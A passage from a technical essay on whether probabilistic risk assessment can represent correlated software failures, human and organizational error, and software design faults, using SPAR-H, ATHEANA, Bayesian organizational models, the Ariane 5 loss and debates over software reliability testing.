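Here μ is the average difficulty, which is also the failure probability of a single program, and σ² is the variance of difficulty across inputs. If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be just μ². This is true only if σ² is zero, meaning every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications.

For example, suppose 10 percent of inputs are hard, and each program has a 0.1 chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. A single program fails with probability μ = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is the sum of μ² (0.0001) and the variance (0.0009). Joint failure is therefore ten times as likely as it would be if the programs failed independently, although neither programmer copied from the other. Once the first program has failed, the input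 must be a hard one, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

These figures almost match those for the two valves, where Q was 0.01, β was 0.1 and the answer was 0.00108. The same reasoning applies to machinery. Two valves from different makers that share no parts may still both be more likely to stick in a hard frost.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects majority voting. They assumed a spread of difficulty in which about 99 percent of inputs cause no program to fail and a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs. Bringing the failure rate of the majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if failures were independent, but takes seventeen with this spread of difficulty. If more than half of all programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding programs makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong on that input.

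They acknowledge that they invented their spread of difficulty because hardly anyone had measured one. The formula also averages over randomly chosen pairs of programs. Two particular programs that fail on entirely different inputs will never fail together, which is better than independence, so deliberately making versions different can help. Knight and Leveson drew a similar lesson and pointed to hardware engineers as the model. In their account, these engineers worked out how parts could fail together and changed the design, rather than relying on redundancy alone to deal with common design faults. This description of engineering practice is more generous than Leveson's later one, in which analysts assume independence.

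An analyst can include the corrected figure in a fault tree by adding one event, "both programs fail on the same input", with probability μ² + σ². Finding σ² is harder. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for the most demanding uses no experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently, and that the subjective arguments for assuming independence are too weak. An analyst without a defensible figure can still assume the worst case by setting β to 1, which means the second program adds no protection.

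## Can they represent human error and the organization behind it?

The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked independently and still made the same mistakes, because they found the same things hard. Operators who share a control room, a training course and an employer have many more reasons to make the same mistakes. Leveson argues that analysts treat operators as unreliable parts and leave out the managers above them. PRA analysts have estimated operators' errors for decades, but their methods for modeling the organization are still mostly at the research stage.

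Human error accounts for much of the risk. *Theorizing and Quantifying Organizational and Social Factors in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Pence, 2020) cites a government review of 48 of the riskier events at American nuclear plants between 1992 and 1997. Human error was a root cause of 37 of them. In the 23 events that the reviewers could quantify, it contributed on average 62 percent of the increase in risk. Some of the important errors were latent, such as maintenance mistakes that stay hidden until somebody needs the equipment.

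### One operator's error, step by step

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a PRA in which analysts identify human errors and estimate their probabilities. Leveson's description fits the earliest methods well. In *Human Reliability Analysis*, a critique for managers, French, Bedford and colleagues (2011) agree that those methods essentially treated the operator as one more component.

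Later methods adjust the probability of error to the situation. One of them, SPAR-H, is in "widespread use among industry and regulators", according to Boring and Blackman. The NRC published the SPAR-H manual in 2005, and *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how the agency's analysts should apply the method.

In the pressure tank example, the primary valve has stuck, and the operator has to realize this and open the backup. The operator is new to the job and unexpected alarms are sounding, but there are 45 minutes to respond and 30 would normally be enough. The analyst proceeds as follows.

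1. Split the task into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from reading the gauges to deciding what to do, and action covers carrying it out. The manual gives diagnosis a nominal error probability of 0.01 and action 0.001.

2. Rate eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the equipment, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier. For diagnosis, low training multiplies the probability by 10, high stress by 2 and extra time by 0.1. For action, low training multiplies it by 3 and high stress by 2, and the time is nominal, which leaves the figure alone.

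3. Multiply, then add the two parts:

   diagnosis: 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.02

   action: 0.001 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 0.006

   total: about 0.026

4. Adjust for dependence on earlier errors. Suppose the operator could also save the tank by shutting off the gas supply, and that this task too has an error probability of 0.026. If the two errors were independent, the operator would make both about 7 times in 10,000. But an operator who wrongly believes that the tank is venting has no reason to do either task. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. At the "high" level, the probability of the second error, given the first, is (1 + 0.026) / 2, or about 0.51. The operator then makes both errors about 13 times in 1,000, roughly 20 times as often.

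5. Check that the result is not absurdly small. Whaley and colleagues suggest a floor of 1 in 100,000 for a single error. Men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one per million hours, so a smaller figure would have to allow for the operator dropping dead.

The multiplication in step 3 can also give impossible answers. If the operator had barely enough time, the multiplier for diagnosis would be 10 instead of 0.1, and the product would come to 2. For such cases there is a correction, where N is the nominal probability and M is the product of the multipliers:

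P(error) = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

With N = 0.01 and M = 200, the result is 0.67.

SPAR-H therefore treats an operator somewhat differently from a pump. The probability of error depends on the situation, and the fourth step allows for a false belief that causes one error after another. Whaley and colleagues trace dependence between tasks to such a belief, an incorrect mental model that persists until new information corrects it. STAMP's flawed process model is a similar idea.

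But the analyst has to supply that belief. Whaley and colleagues regard dependence between whole tasks as the exception, and tell analysts to justify it before including it. An analyst who can't think of a reason the operator would be misled will treat the two errors as independent, which gives the lower figure. SPAR-H is only a way of assigning numbers to errors that somebody has already put in the tree, and it gives no guidance on identifying them.

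SPAR-H multiplies the probability of a wrong diagnosis by 50 when the analyst rates the instruments as misleading. In the Air Force accident, for example, an analyst who knew that the "open" light detected only power to the valve could have given the operator's mistake a probability of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, while one who didn't know would have rated the light as normal and arrived at 0.01. The method can therefore represent and quantify this cause, but it does not lead analysts to check the wiring.

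### Conditions that make a wrong action look right

Leveson's stronger argument is that operators do not err at random, and a stress multiplier does not capture what they believe. By 2000, four years before Leveson's first full account of STAMP, the NRC had published ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), a method built on much the same idea.

Its developers were especially concerned with errors of commission, which Apostolakis still counted in 2003 among the things PRAs handled badly. Errors of omission are easy to put in a tree, because the analyst can list the actions the plant needs from its operators and add an event for the failure to perform each one. Wrong actions are harder to list, because an operator could in principle press any button at any moment. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back the emergency cooling water because an instrument led them to think the reactor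 system was too full. An analyst working from a list of required actions would not easily have thought of that error.

ATHEANA analysts make the search manageable by asking when a wrong action would look right. They begin with the accident as operators expect it to unfold, from their training and procedures. Then they look for ways in which a real accident could deviate from this: it might develop more slowly, an instrument might have failed, or a second fault might hide the signs of the first. For each deviation they ask what the operators would believe, and what their rules and habits would then lead them to do. A combination of plant conditions and human factors that makes an error likely is an "error-forcing context". The probability of the error is a sum over these contexts:

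P(error) = Σ P(context) × P(wrong action, given that context)

Suppose that a tank's pressure gauge reads low on one demand in 100. When it does, the operator thinks the tank is safe and leaves the valves shut nine times out of ten. With a working gauge, the operator makes this mistake once in 1,000 times. The total probability of the mistake is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.01, and nine-tenths of it comes from the bad gauge. An analyst who considered only a working gauge would have put the probability at 0.001. Because the bad gauge accounts for most of the risk of error, fitting a second gauge would probably help more than telling operators to be careful.

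This is a real answer to the charge about random error, and it comes close to the fourth step of STPA. It also passes the second test more convincingly than SPAR-H does, because the main part of the work is looking for the misleading situation. Its weakness is that ATHEANA analysts get their probabilities from experts, such as people who train the plant's operators, rather than from a database, so the 0.9 in the example would be an expert's opinion.

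French and colleagues accept that such methods take more account of context, but argue that HRA as a whole still focuses on simple, sequential tasks. Many failures arise elsewhere, for instance when people set strategy or respond to something nobody anticipated. French and colleagues cite a leak that workers discovered in 2005 at the Sellafield nuclear reprocessing plant in England. Information pointing to a problem had been available for months, but staff misinterpreted or dismissed it because they believed the plant had no faults. No single operator missed a required step at a particular moment, so an analyst would have trouble even deciding which event to put in the tree.

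French and colleagues also object to splitting errors into omissions and commissions, because stress, group pressure and culture affect behavior in ways that fit neither category. Some failures result from people behaving reasonably.

### Predictions compared with real crews

In the late 2000s, regulators, research institutes and utilities from several countries tested whether HRA could predict what crews do. In their International HRA Empirical Study, 14 crews of licensed operators worked through simulated accidents in a research control room at Halden, Norway. About a dozen teams of analysts, most of them using different methods, received descriptions of the plant, the crews and the accidents. Without seeing the crews' results, they predicted how likely each of a set of errors was and what would cause it. A separate group then compared the predictions with the results.

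In one scenario, a tube broke in a steam generator, and the crew had to identify the damaged generator and isolate it in time. In the basic version, 1 of the 14 crews was too slow. In a harder version, a break in a steam line hid the usual signs of the leak, and the radiation readings that would have revealed it were missing. Of the same 14 crews, 7 were too slow. Their training had not changed, so the difference came from the situation, as both ATHEANA's developers and Leveson would expect.

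Another comparison used a scenario similar to the Air Force accident. A relief valve did not close fully, and the crew had to shut a second valve behind it. All seven crews whose indicator wrongly showed the relief valve as closed missed the time limit, while the seven whose indicator showed it as open all met it.

Most teams of analysts recognized that some tasks were harder than others and named some of the right reasons. But their probabilities for the same error often differed by a factor of ten or more, and several teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. No method was consistently the best. Teams that had worked out in detail what the crews would see and think generally gave better explanations, though not always better probabilities. Two teams using SPAR-H reached different results, and a later study at an American plant, in which several teams applied each method, confirmed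 that the results depend heavily on the analyst.

Fourteen crews are too few to check a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the study could test only the larger probabilities. It also did little to test whether the methods can find errors, which Leveson says they do badly, because the organizers told the analysts which errors to assess.

These results fit French and colleagues' distinction between two uses of HRA. Designers can use it to find and roughly rank the errors that a system makes likely, then improve the system. Regulators can use it to support an overall probability of failure. French and colleagues think HRA has great potential for design, but that quantitative HRA is not good enough for the regulators' purpose. One reason is that people can defeat several safety barriers at once, as operators at Chernobyl did under pressure to finish an experiment on time.

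The NRC has since developed another family of methods, IDHEAS. In the version for assessing events at plants, analysts consider how an operator's task could fail in detection, understanding, decision-making, action or coordination between teams. The NRC has also replaced the general levels of dependence with an examination of how a first failed action changes the situation for the next. This moves routine HRA closer to ATHEANA, but it doesn't settle how to combine the factors. The NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how IDHEAS combines them.

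### What PRAs already include about management

The defenders concede the critics' main point about organizations, which is that current PRAs do not represent organizational factors explicitly. Pence, who works on adding these factors to PRA, reports a "reasonable consensus" among researchers on this. Some practitioners reply that PRAs include the factors implicitly. A 2002 workshop report from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, argued that bad management has already affected the numbers, because failure records come from plants run by real managers and estimates of operators' errors draw on simulator sessions with crews trained by real organizations.

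This defense is fair for an industry average but poor for a plant that has changed. If a company halves its maintenance budget today, its PRA will keep using failure rates from before the cut until enough equipment has failed to change them. The workshop report itself acknowledged that many HRA methods could not reflect the effects of organizational change. Pence adds that analysts seldom model latent errors separately and instead include them in the equipment's failure rate. A reader of the PRA then sees that a pump fails slightly more often, but not the decision that led to it.

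SPAR-H does represent management explicitly in one place, its eighth factor, work processes, which Whaley and colleagues call a "catch-all". It covers safety culture, planning, supervision, communication and management policy, including retaliation against staff who raise concerns. In the 2005 manual, a rating of "poor" multiplies the chance of a wrong action by five. It doubles the chance of a wrong diagnosis, however badly the plant is run, which is the same multiplier the manual gives for a noisy control room.

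### From a management decision to a basic event

Researchers have tried to do better since the 1990s. In the Work Process Analysis Model of 1994, which Apostolakis helped develop, the analyst breaks a job such as repairing a pump into its steps, from setting priorities and planning to returning the pump to service, and then asks which organizational factors affect each step. Components that pass through the same badly run process become more likely to fail together, so the analyst raises the probabilities of the cut sets that contain them. At Bhopal, the model would have linked the scrubber, the flare tower and the refrigeration unit through the process that should have maintained all three.

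Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi (2007), in *On the Theoretical Foundations and Principles of Organizational Safety Risk Analysis*, proposed a fuller model called SoTeRiA (Socio-Technical Risk Analysis). It connects a company's safety culture to its practices, such as hiring and training, and to the safety climate among its employees. These affect how individuals and work groups perform, which in turn affects the events in the PRA. Mohaghegh, Kazemi and Mosleh (2009), in *Incorporating organizational factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) of complex socio-technical systems*, joined such a model to a fault tree for airline maintenance and used simulation to follow the effects over time.

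Analysts usually link the organization to the tree with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each item has a table giving its probability for every combination of values its causes can take. Once the analyst has filled in the tables, a change anywhere in the diagram alters the probabilities further along.

The most detailed example comes from Pence, Sakurahara and colleagues, in *Data-theoretic methodology and computational platform to quantify organizational factors*, who in 2019 modeled the training program of a nuclear plant. Their table for the last step in the network is:

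| Training procedures and facilities | Instructors' performance | Chance of poor training |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.02 |
| Good | Poor | 0.07 |
| Poor | Good | 0.13 |
| Poor | Poor | 0.50 |

Suppose managers cut instructors' preparation time, one of the items in the network, and this raises the chance that instructors perform poorly from 10 to 50 percent (both figures are invented). If the procedures and facilities are good, the chance of poor training rises from 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.025 to 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.045.

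Now suppose that poor training means the "low" rating in SPAR-H, which multiplies the chance of a wrong diagnosis by 10. If p is the chance of poor training and all else is nominal, the probability of the basic event "the operator makes a wrong diagnosis" is:

0.01 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × p

The management decision raises the probability of a wrong diagnosis from about 0.0123 to 0.0141, or by 15 percent. The effect is larger for accidents that require several errors, because the same training program serves every operator. If an accident requires two wrong diagnoses that are independent apart from the training, its probability is 0.01² × (1 − p) + 0.1² × p, which rises from about 0.00035 to 0.00055, or by more than half. Most of this probability comes from the shared training, just as the programs failed together because they shared the same hard inputs.

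So a PRA can express a management decision, in this example using only a table and a multiplier. However, the last link is an assumption. Pence and colleagues had not yet worked out how to translate their estimate of training quality into a SPAR-H rating, and listed this as future work.

### How good are the numbers?

Leveson's complaint about organizational factors was that analysts have no sound way to obtain a probability. Pence and colleagues tried two ways.

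First, they used published documents. An analyst finds a statement that one item influences another, judges how strong a link it describes, and converts that judgment into a number using a scale that climate scientists developed for words such as "likely". For example, one document recommends a careful review of job descriptions when setting entry requirements for trainees. The analyst took this to mean that a good job analysis is "likely" to lead to a good evaluation of trainees' skills, which is 0.78 on the scale. Averaging this with the figures from two other documents, weighted by the documents' credibility and the analyst's own confidence, gave 0.86. Such a number is better than an arbitrary guess because anyone can trace and dispute it. But it measures how strong a link the analyst sees in the documents' wording, not how often good job analyses lead to good evaluations.

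Second, they searched the plant's corrective action program, where nuclear plants log problems. They used a computer to look for training-related keywords in about 15,000 reports from one year.

The probability of poor training was 0.0296 when estimated from the documents and 0.00023 when estimated from the plant's records, which is almost 130 times lower. Pence and colleagues combined the two statistically and obtained a median of 0.0039. They assumed in doing this that either estimate could plausibly lie between 0.005 and 0.1, although the plant's figure is far below that range. They describe their numerical results as a demonstration, unfit for direct use in practice.

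The plant's figure also depends on how people report problems, because it comes from the share of reports that mention training. A plant where staff overlook training problems would look better than one where they notice them. A plant could also improve its figure by logging more trivial faults of other kinds. Pence and colleagues recognize this bias and propose counting training problems per task that operators perform. In a dissertation the following year, Pence used event reports from the whole American industry and got an estimate of 0.0000007.

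These estimates do not measure quite the same thing, but an analyst has to enter one of them. In the formula above, 0.0296 raises the chance of a wrong diagnosis by 27 percent, 0.0039 raises it by 3.5 percent, and the latest figure has no visible effect, so the choice determines whether training affects the plant's calculated risk. On the third test, Leveson's complaint still applies to this model, even though its developers have been unusually open about where each number came from.

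The ranking of causes may be more useful than the probability. When Pence and colleagues set each item in the network to "good" in turn, better program design reduced the chance of poor training the most, by about 27 percent, followed by better training procedures at 26 percent and better instructors at 22 percent. A manager could act on this ranking, although the differences are small and it is based only on the figures from documents.

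The case study is weaker on the second test than it first appears. The researchers chose training because an independent review of a plant had already identified it as important to risk. Their network also omits several influences on training, including cultural factors and management's attitude to it. A single allowance for missing causes covers all of these, much as a beta factor covers unknown shared causes. Nobody can inspect this allowance, so analysts cannot use the network to examine the attitudes that Leveson most wants them to study.

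The effect of culture is also hard to measure from data. Pence cites an analysis of 392 reports of events that affected more than one reactor at a site between 2000 and 2011, which attributed 44 percent to organizational dependencies. But an NRC study in 2014 found no statistically significant correlation between the results of safety climate surveys at American plants and the plants' rates of accidents and incidents. Surveys may be a poor measure, since employees' answers depend partly on what their supervisors tell them. Without a better measure, an analyst has little basis for estimating how much a weak safety culture should raise the probability of a pump failure.

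Systems theorists avoid this difficulty by not estimating the probability. Leveson has also simulated how safety in an organization changes over time. Pence points out that these simulations lack a detailed PRA-style model of the technical system, so they do not show how a management decision affects, say, the frequency of core damage.

### Who uses the organizational models?

In ordinary practice, explicit modeling goes little further than the multiplier for work processes. Regulators and operators have supported research on fuller models. The Federal Aviation Administration sponsored the original work on SoTeRiA, and staff at the South Texas nuclear plant reviewed the training model. According to the SoTeRiA Lab's *NSF Project Description*, the later work, funded by the US National Science Foundation, should give regulators and companies information for their decisions. These accounts describe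 intended uses, and none reports that a regulator or plant has based a decision on the results.

The amount of modeling required is one obstacle. Pence and colleagues built a network for one part of one organization's training, and acknowledge that connecting every organizational factor to every factor in HRA would be impractical. They suggest using the PRA to find the human errors that contribute most to risk, and modeling the organization only behind those. That would save work, but it relies on the existing PRA to identify where management matters. If an error is missing from the PRA, or rated as negligible on the assumption of good management, the organization behind it would not be modeled.

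The field has made little progress since. Cheng, Tabibzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and Conceptual Modeling for Organizational Factors Affecting Operational Safety*, find that HRA studies still give organizational factors limited consideration and rarely examine how these factors work. They propose another Bayesian network and call it a first step toward including an organizational model in HRA, 18 years after Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi proposed SoTeRiA.

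## Can they represent design errors and software?

A program does not deteriorate over time as pumps and organizations do. If it gives a dangerous answer today, it would have given the same answer to the same input on the day its developers finished it. Engineers call such failures systematic, in contrast to the random failures of parts that break or corrode. Leveson argues that systematic failures have no place in a calculation of risk. Her 2024 slides, *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees*, list design errors and software among the things "for which there are no probabilities".

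The accident record strengthens the charge. According to Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the industry's standard did not meet its requirements. In several accidents the software met its requirements, but the requirements were dangerous. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway. Its spoilers and reverse thrust had come on late, partly because a requirement allowed them only when both main landing-gear legs sensed the aircraft's weight. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. A "software fails" event in a fault tree would not have described what happened in these accidents, whatever probability the analyst gave it.

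### The first Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight and exploded. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to a single conversion between two number formats.

The Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units, one active and one backup, which measured its attitude and movement. Both ran the same software, which came from the older Ariane 4. Part of that software aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, although it served no purpose after lift-off. On the Ariane 4, leaving it running had let engineers restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989, but the Ariane 5 did not need this feature.

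During the flight, this routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than the Ariane 4, so the value was too large and the conversion caused an error. The unit then shut down its processor, as its specification required. The backup had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the flight computer treated as flight data, and the computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

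The engineers had considered this type of error. They identified seven variables that might overflow but protected only four, to save computing capacity. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against the Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements. Le Lann (1996) argues in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* that the real causes were faults in capturing requirements and sizing the computer system, not software errors.

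Crawford takes the pre-launch estimate of a 98.5 percent chance of success from *Aviation Week*, gives no calculation behind it, and argues that the real chance was zero because the design guaranteed the crash. The inquiry also blamed the Ariane engineers' habit of planning only for random hardware failures, which Leveson would recognize. Shutting off a unit and switching to its twin makes sense if the unit has broken down, but here both units had a design error, so the rule shut off two units whose hardware was working.

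A fault tree can easily express this cause. The investigators themselves started from the rocket's destruction and worked back one cause at a time. Suppose, with invented figures, that each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down in flight. If the breakdowns are independent, the rocket loses both units once in a million flights. Now let O stand for "the conversion overflows", and place it under both:

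loss of guidance = O or (first unit breaks down and second unit breaks down)

On the Ariane 5's trajectory, O and the loss were both certain. The two units ran identical software, so they were even more likely to fail together than the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The harder questions are whether anyone would have thought of O before the launch, and whether an analyst could have given it a probability.

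### The situations that software meets

Defenders of probability reply that although the program may be predictable, the situations it meets are not. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, point out that "systematic" means only that a fault always causes a failure when the same input arrives in the same state. Users still can't predict when failures will occur, because they don't know which inputs will arrive or which of those would trigger a fault. In their 2002 letter, Vesely and colleagues similarly treat a "random" failure as having a cause like any other, but hold that a probability distribution can describe the pattern of failures over time.

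Garrett and Apostolakis (1999), in *Context in the Risk Assessment of Digital Systems*, developed this idea into a method. They agree with the critics that software does not behave probabilistically. It fails when it encounters a context for which nobody designed it properly. They therefore apply to software the "error-forcing contexts" that ATHEANA analysts look for when they study operators. NASA's context-based software risk model uses the same reasoning, and the formula has the same form as the one for human error:

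P(unsafe output) = Σ P(context) × P(unsafe output, given that context)

Suppose a computer now opens the tank's primary relief valve when the pressure gets too high. The invented figures below describe three contexts in which this might happen.

| Context | Share of pressure rises | Chance that the computer leaves the valve shut | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rise in pressure | 0.989 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
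| Fast rise in pressure | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Any rise within a minute of a restart | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0010 |

The total is about 0.0013. The chance in the last row is 1 because the program ignores the pressure gauge for a minute after it restarts. This pure design error produces the same result every time, yet the analyst can give it a probability because the rate of restarts is measurable. It accounts for about three-quarters of the total, so correcting it would reduce the total to about 0.0003.

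The formula gives a sensible answer for the Ariane software too. Horizontal speeds high enough to cause the overflow did not arise on the Ariane 4, so the error added nothing to the risk, but they arose on every Ariane 5 flight, where the probability of failure was 1. In the mailing-list exchange *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Tudor (2015) granted that the environment is almost certainly random but insisted that the software is not and so has no reliability of its own. The other side largely agrees. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, write that a program's reliability always means its reliability in a particular environment. That is enough for a fault tree, which needs only the probability of an unsafe output in one particular system.

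This reply therefore answers the objection that software can't have a probability, but analysts still have to find the contexts. Garrett and Apostolakis find them with event trees, fault trees and the Dynamic Flowgraph Methodology. In this method, the analyst models how values pass between the software and the physical system over time, then traces an unwanted state back to the combinations of conditions that would produce it. These combinations, called prime implicants, are closely related to minimal cut sets.

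The search can reveal a context that nobody had in mind, but only if the model contains the relevant facts. An analyst whose model included the Ariane 5's trajectory could have traced the failure back to the overflow, but an analyst who relied on the unit's requirements would not have had the trajectory. In the tank example, an analyst who did not know what the program does after a restart would have calculated 0.0003 and could not have told from the result that anything was missing.

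Leveson's remark about the miswired indicator light also applies here. Anyone who finds such an error should correct it instead of estimating its probability. After the developers correct the errors they know about, much of the remaining risk comes from contexts that nobody has found, and the analyst has to estimate that risk another way.

### How little testing can show

The obvious way is to test the program under realistic conditions. If it fails on a fraction p of demands, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99 percent confident that p is no higher than some target, a tester needs enough tests that a program exactly at the target would have at most a 1 percent chance of passing them all:

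(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n must be at least about 4.6 / p

A target of one failure in 1,000 demands requires 4,600 tests without a failure, and a target of one in 10,000 requires 46,000. Engineers can run that many. The software-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, with a hard-wired system as a second line of defense. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that the system met this target. Analysts can therefore enter a probability for this kind of system in the tree and support it with evidence.

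An airliner's most critical systems, by contrast, must have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, a tester would need 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or more than 500,000 years, to show that a system meets this target. The target is reasonable, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years it still leaves roughly a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

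Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by another route. They imagine an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The observer should then believe that:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify a 50% chance of another thousand, but very little confidence in a million. Someone who claims a million hours after a thousand-hour test must have believed the program was reliable before testing it, and needs to explain why.

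Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more slowly as testing continues, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In data from one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

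All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Daniels and Tudor consider that assumption unwarranted for most software. They describe one program that runs perfectly 65,535 times before a counter overflows on the next run, and another that runs for four years until it reaches February 29. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that both examples break the known rules for such a calculation. Each trial must start from the same known state, and the operating conditions must be the ones in which people will use the system. Ladkin gives a reactor's emergency shutdown device, which clears its memory after each use, as an example of a system that can satisfy these rules.

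Ladkin is right that misuse does not discredit the method, and Daniels and Tudor accept the assumption for a simple safety interlock with no memory. Their examples are still a fair warning about large programs that run continuously, where an analyst may not know everything that affects the outcome. Engineers did rely on the Ariane 4's good flight record under different conditions.

Cheaper computers have made longer simulated tests possible. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that doubts about the test equipment matter more in longer tests, including whether it can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. Expert judgement can't easily make up for these limits in testing. Strigini (1996) argues in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* that an expert who predicts less than one failure in a billion hours would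 need to have seen several similar products that convincingly achieved that rate.

### Leaving design errors to other engineers

Another defense is that nobody meant a fault tree to catch design errors by itself, because other parts of the safety process deal with them. In civil aviation, an approach called development assurance sets stricter standards for specifying, reviewing and testing software when an error would have more serious consequences. The aviation standard is DO-178C, and Daniels and Tudor quote its warning that reaching a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Safety analysts use failure rates for hardware, but confidence in the software rests on how it was developed.

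Daniels and Tudor point to nearly 30 years of experience with this standard and its predecessors, and to the 27,000 jet airliners then in service. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is extraordinarily impressive, but reply that it became known only after long use and does not show that the next design will be as good. In their 1993 paper, they calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, its chance of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, the next product would still have a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. They add that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument.

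At least one regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, shares some of these doubts. It told a meeting that it would not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a shared error that disables all the flight controls. Daniels and Tudor, one of whom attended, object that the document setting out this position was a draft the agency never formally issued.

A more serious weakness is that the software team and the analyst who draws the fault tree can both miss a wrong requirement. The team shows that the program meets its requirements, and the analyst assumes that the software is correct. Daniels and Tudor call requirements the weak link in aviation software. The Ariane 5's supplier had likewise followed the specification it received.

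Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, gives examples of software errors that aviation's usual analyses missed. In 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched up and down without pilot command after leaving Perth, Australia. In 2008 an Airbus A330 did the same near Learmonth, injuring people on board, after its flight computers accepted false readings from a faulty data unit. Ladkin, who defends statistical testing of software, thinks the traditional methods could never have found such errors. But Ladkin would rather improve those methods step by step than ask engineers to learn a new model of accidents. One such improvement would be a way to check whether a fault tree is complete.

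Daniels and Tudor want engineers to use formal methods, which apply mathematical proof to requirements and programs. In a trial they describe, researchers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of automotive software. Manual review, a commercial checking tool and a proof-based tool from Tudor's company each found all 48. The proof-based tool was much faster and also found a 49th error that nobody had planted. But Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. For example, engineers who assumed the Ariane 4's trajectory could have proved that the conversion would never overflow.

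Leveson does not accept this defense either. In the 2024 slides, she dismisses the American military's comparable practice of setting a "level of rigor" for software as "meaningless".

### Using STPA to find the events

Some nuclear engineers combine the two approaches. In HAZCADS, from the Electric Power Research Institute, and RESHA, from Idaho National Laboratory, analysts use STPA to find unsafe control actions in digital systems and then enter them as events in a fault tree. RESHA's developers paid particular attention to redundant digital equipment that could all go wrong in the same way.

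One scenario in Leveson's slides combines a stuck valve with a software design error. Two relief valves protect a vessel, and the operator controls the primary valve through a computer. The computer sends the command to open, but the valve sticks. The software records the valve as open once it has sent the command and reports this to the operator, who therefore leaves the backup valve shut. Leveson presents this as a scenario that STPA identifies but a fault tree omits.

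This case is almost the same as the Air Force accident, except that the flaw is in a line of code instead of the wiring of a light. Once STPA has identified the flaw, the analyst can add it to the tank's tree in the same way as the light. The flaw is either in the design or not, so the analyst can calculate the result with and without it instead of estimating a probability. If the operator always trusts the computer, bursts become about 50 times as frequent, as they did with the light. If STPA has found hundreds of scenarios, that increase gives the designers a reason to deal with this one early.

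Engineers who adopt a hybrid approach agree with Leveson that analysts do not reliably find unsafe software behavior by drawing fault trees. They also concede to the defenders that a fault tree can represent such behavior once somebody has found it, and that a list of scenarios does not show how each one combines with stuck valves and blocked pipes. Leveson resists the concession to the defenders. The slides state that analysts "cannot just add quantification to STPA scenarios", and suggest ranking findings by something other than likelihood, such as how well designers can mitigate them.

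That warning is partly justified. Many unsafe control actions depend on timing, such as opening a valve too late, and the analyst has to decide how late is too late before entering the action as an event that either happens or doesn't. To calculate a full probability, and not just compare designs, the analyst also has to estimate how often the software will act unsafely, which testing can't establish for a very reliable system.

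A hybrid analysis will also miss whatever its STPA stage misses. Ladkin recalls that in 2010 the computer scientist Daniel Jackson used Alloy, a language for checking designs by computer, to rework an example from Leveson's book, and found problems that the STPA had missed. A member of Ladkin's group then used another method on the same example and found others that Jackson seemed to have missed.

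## Do they force causes into a single line?

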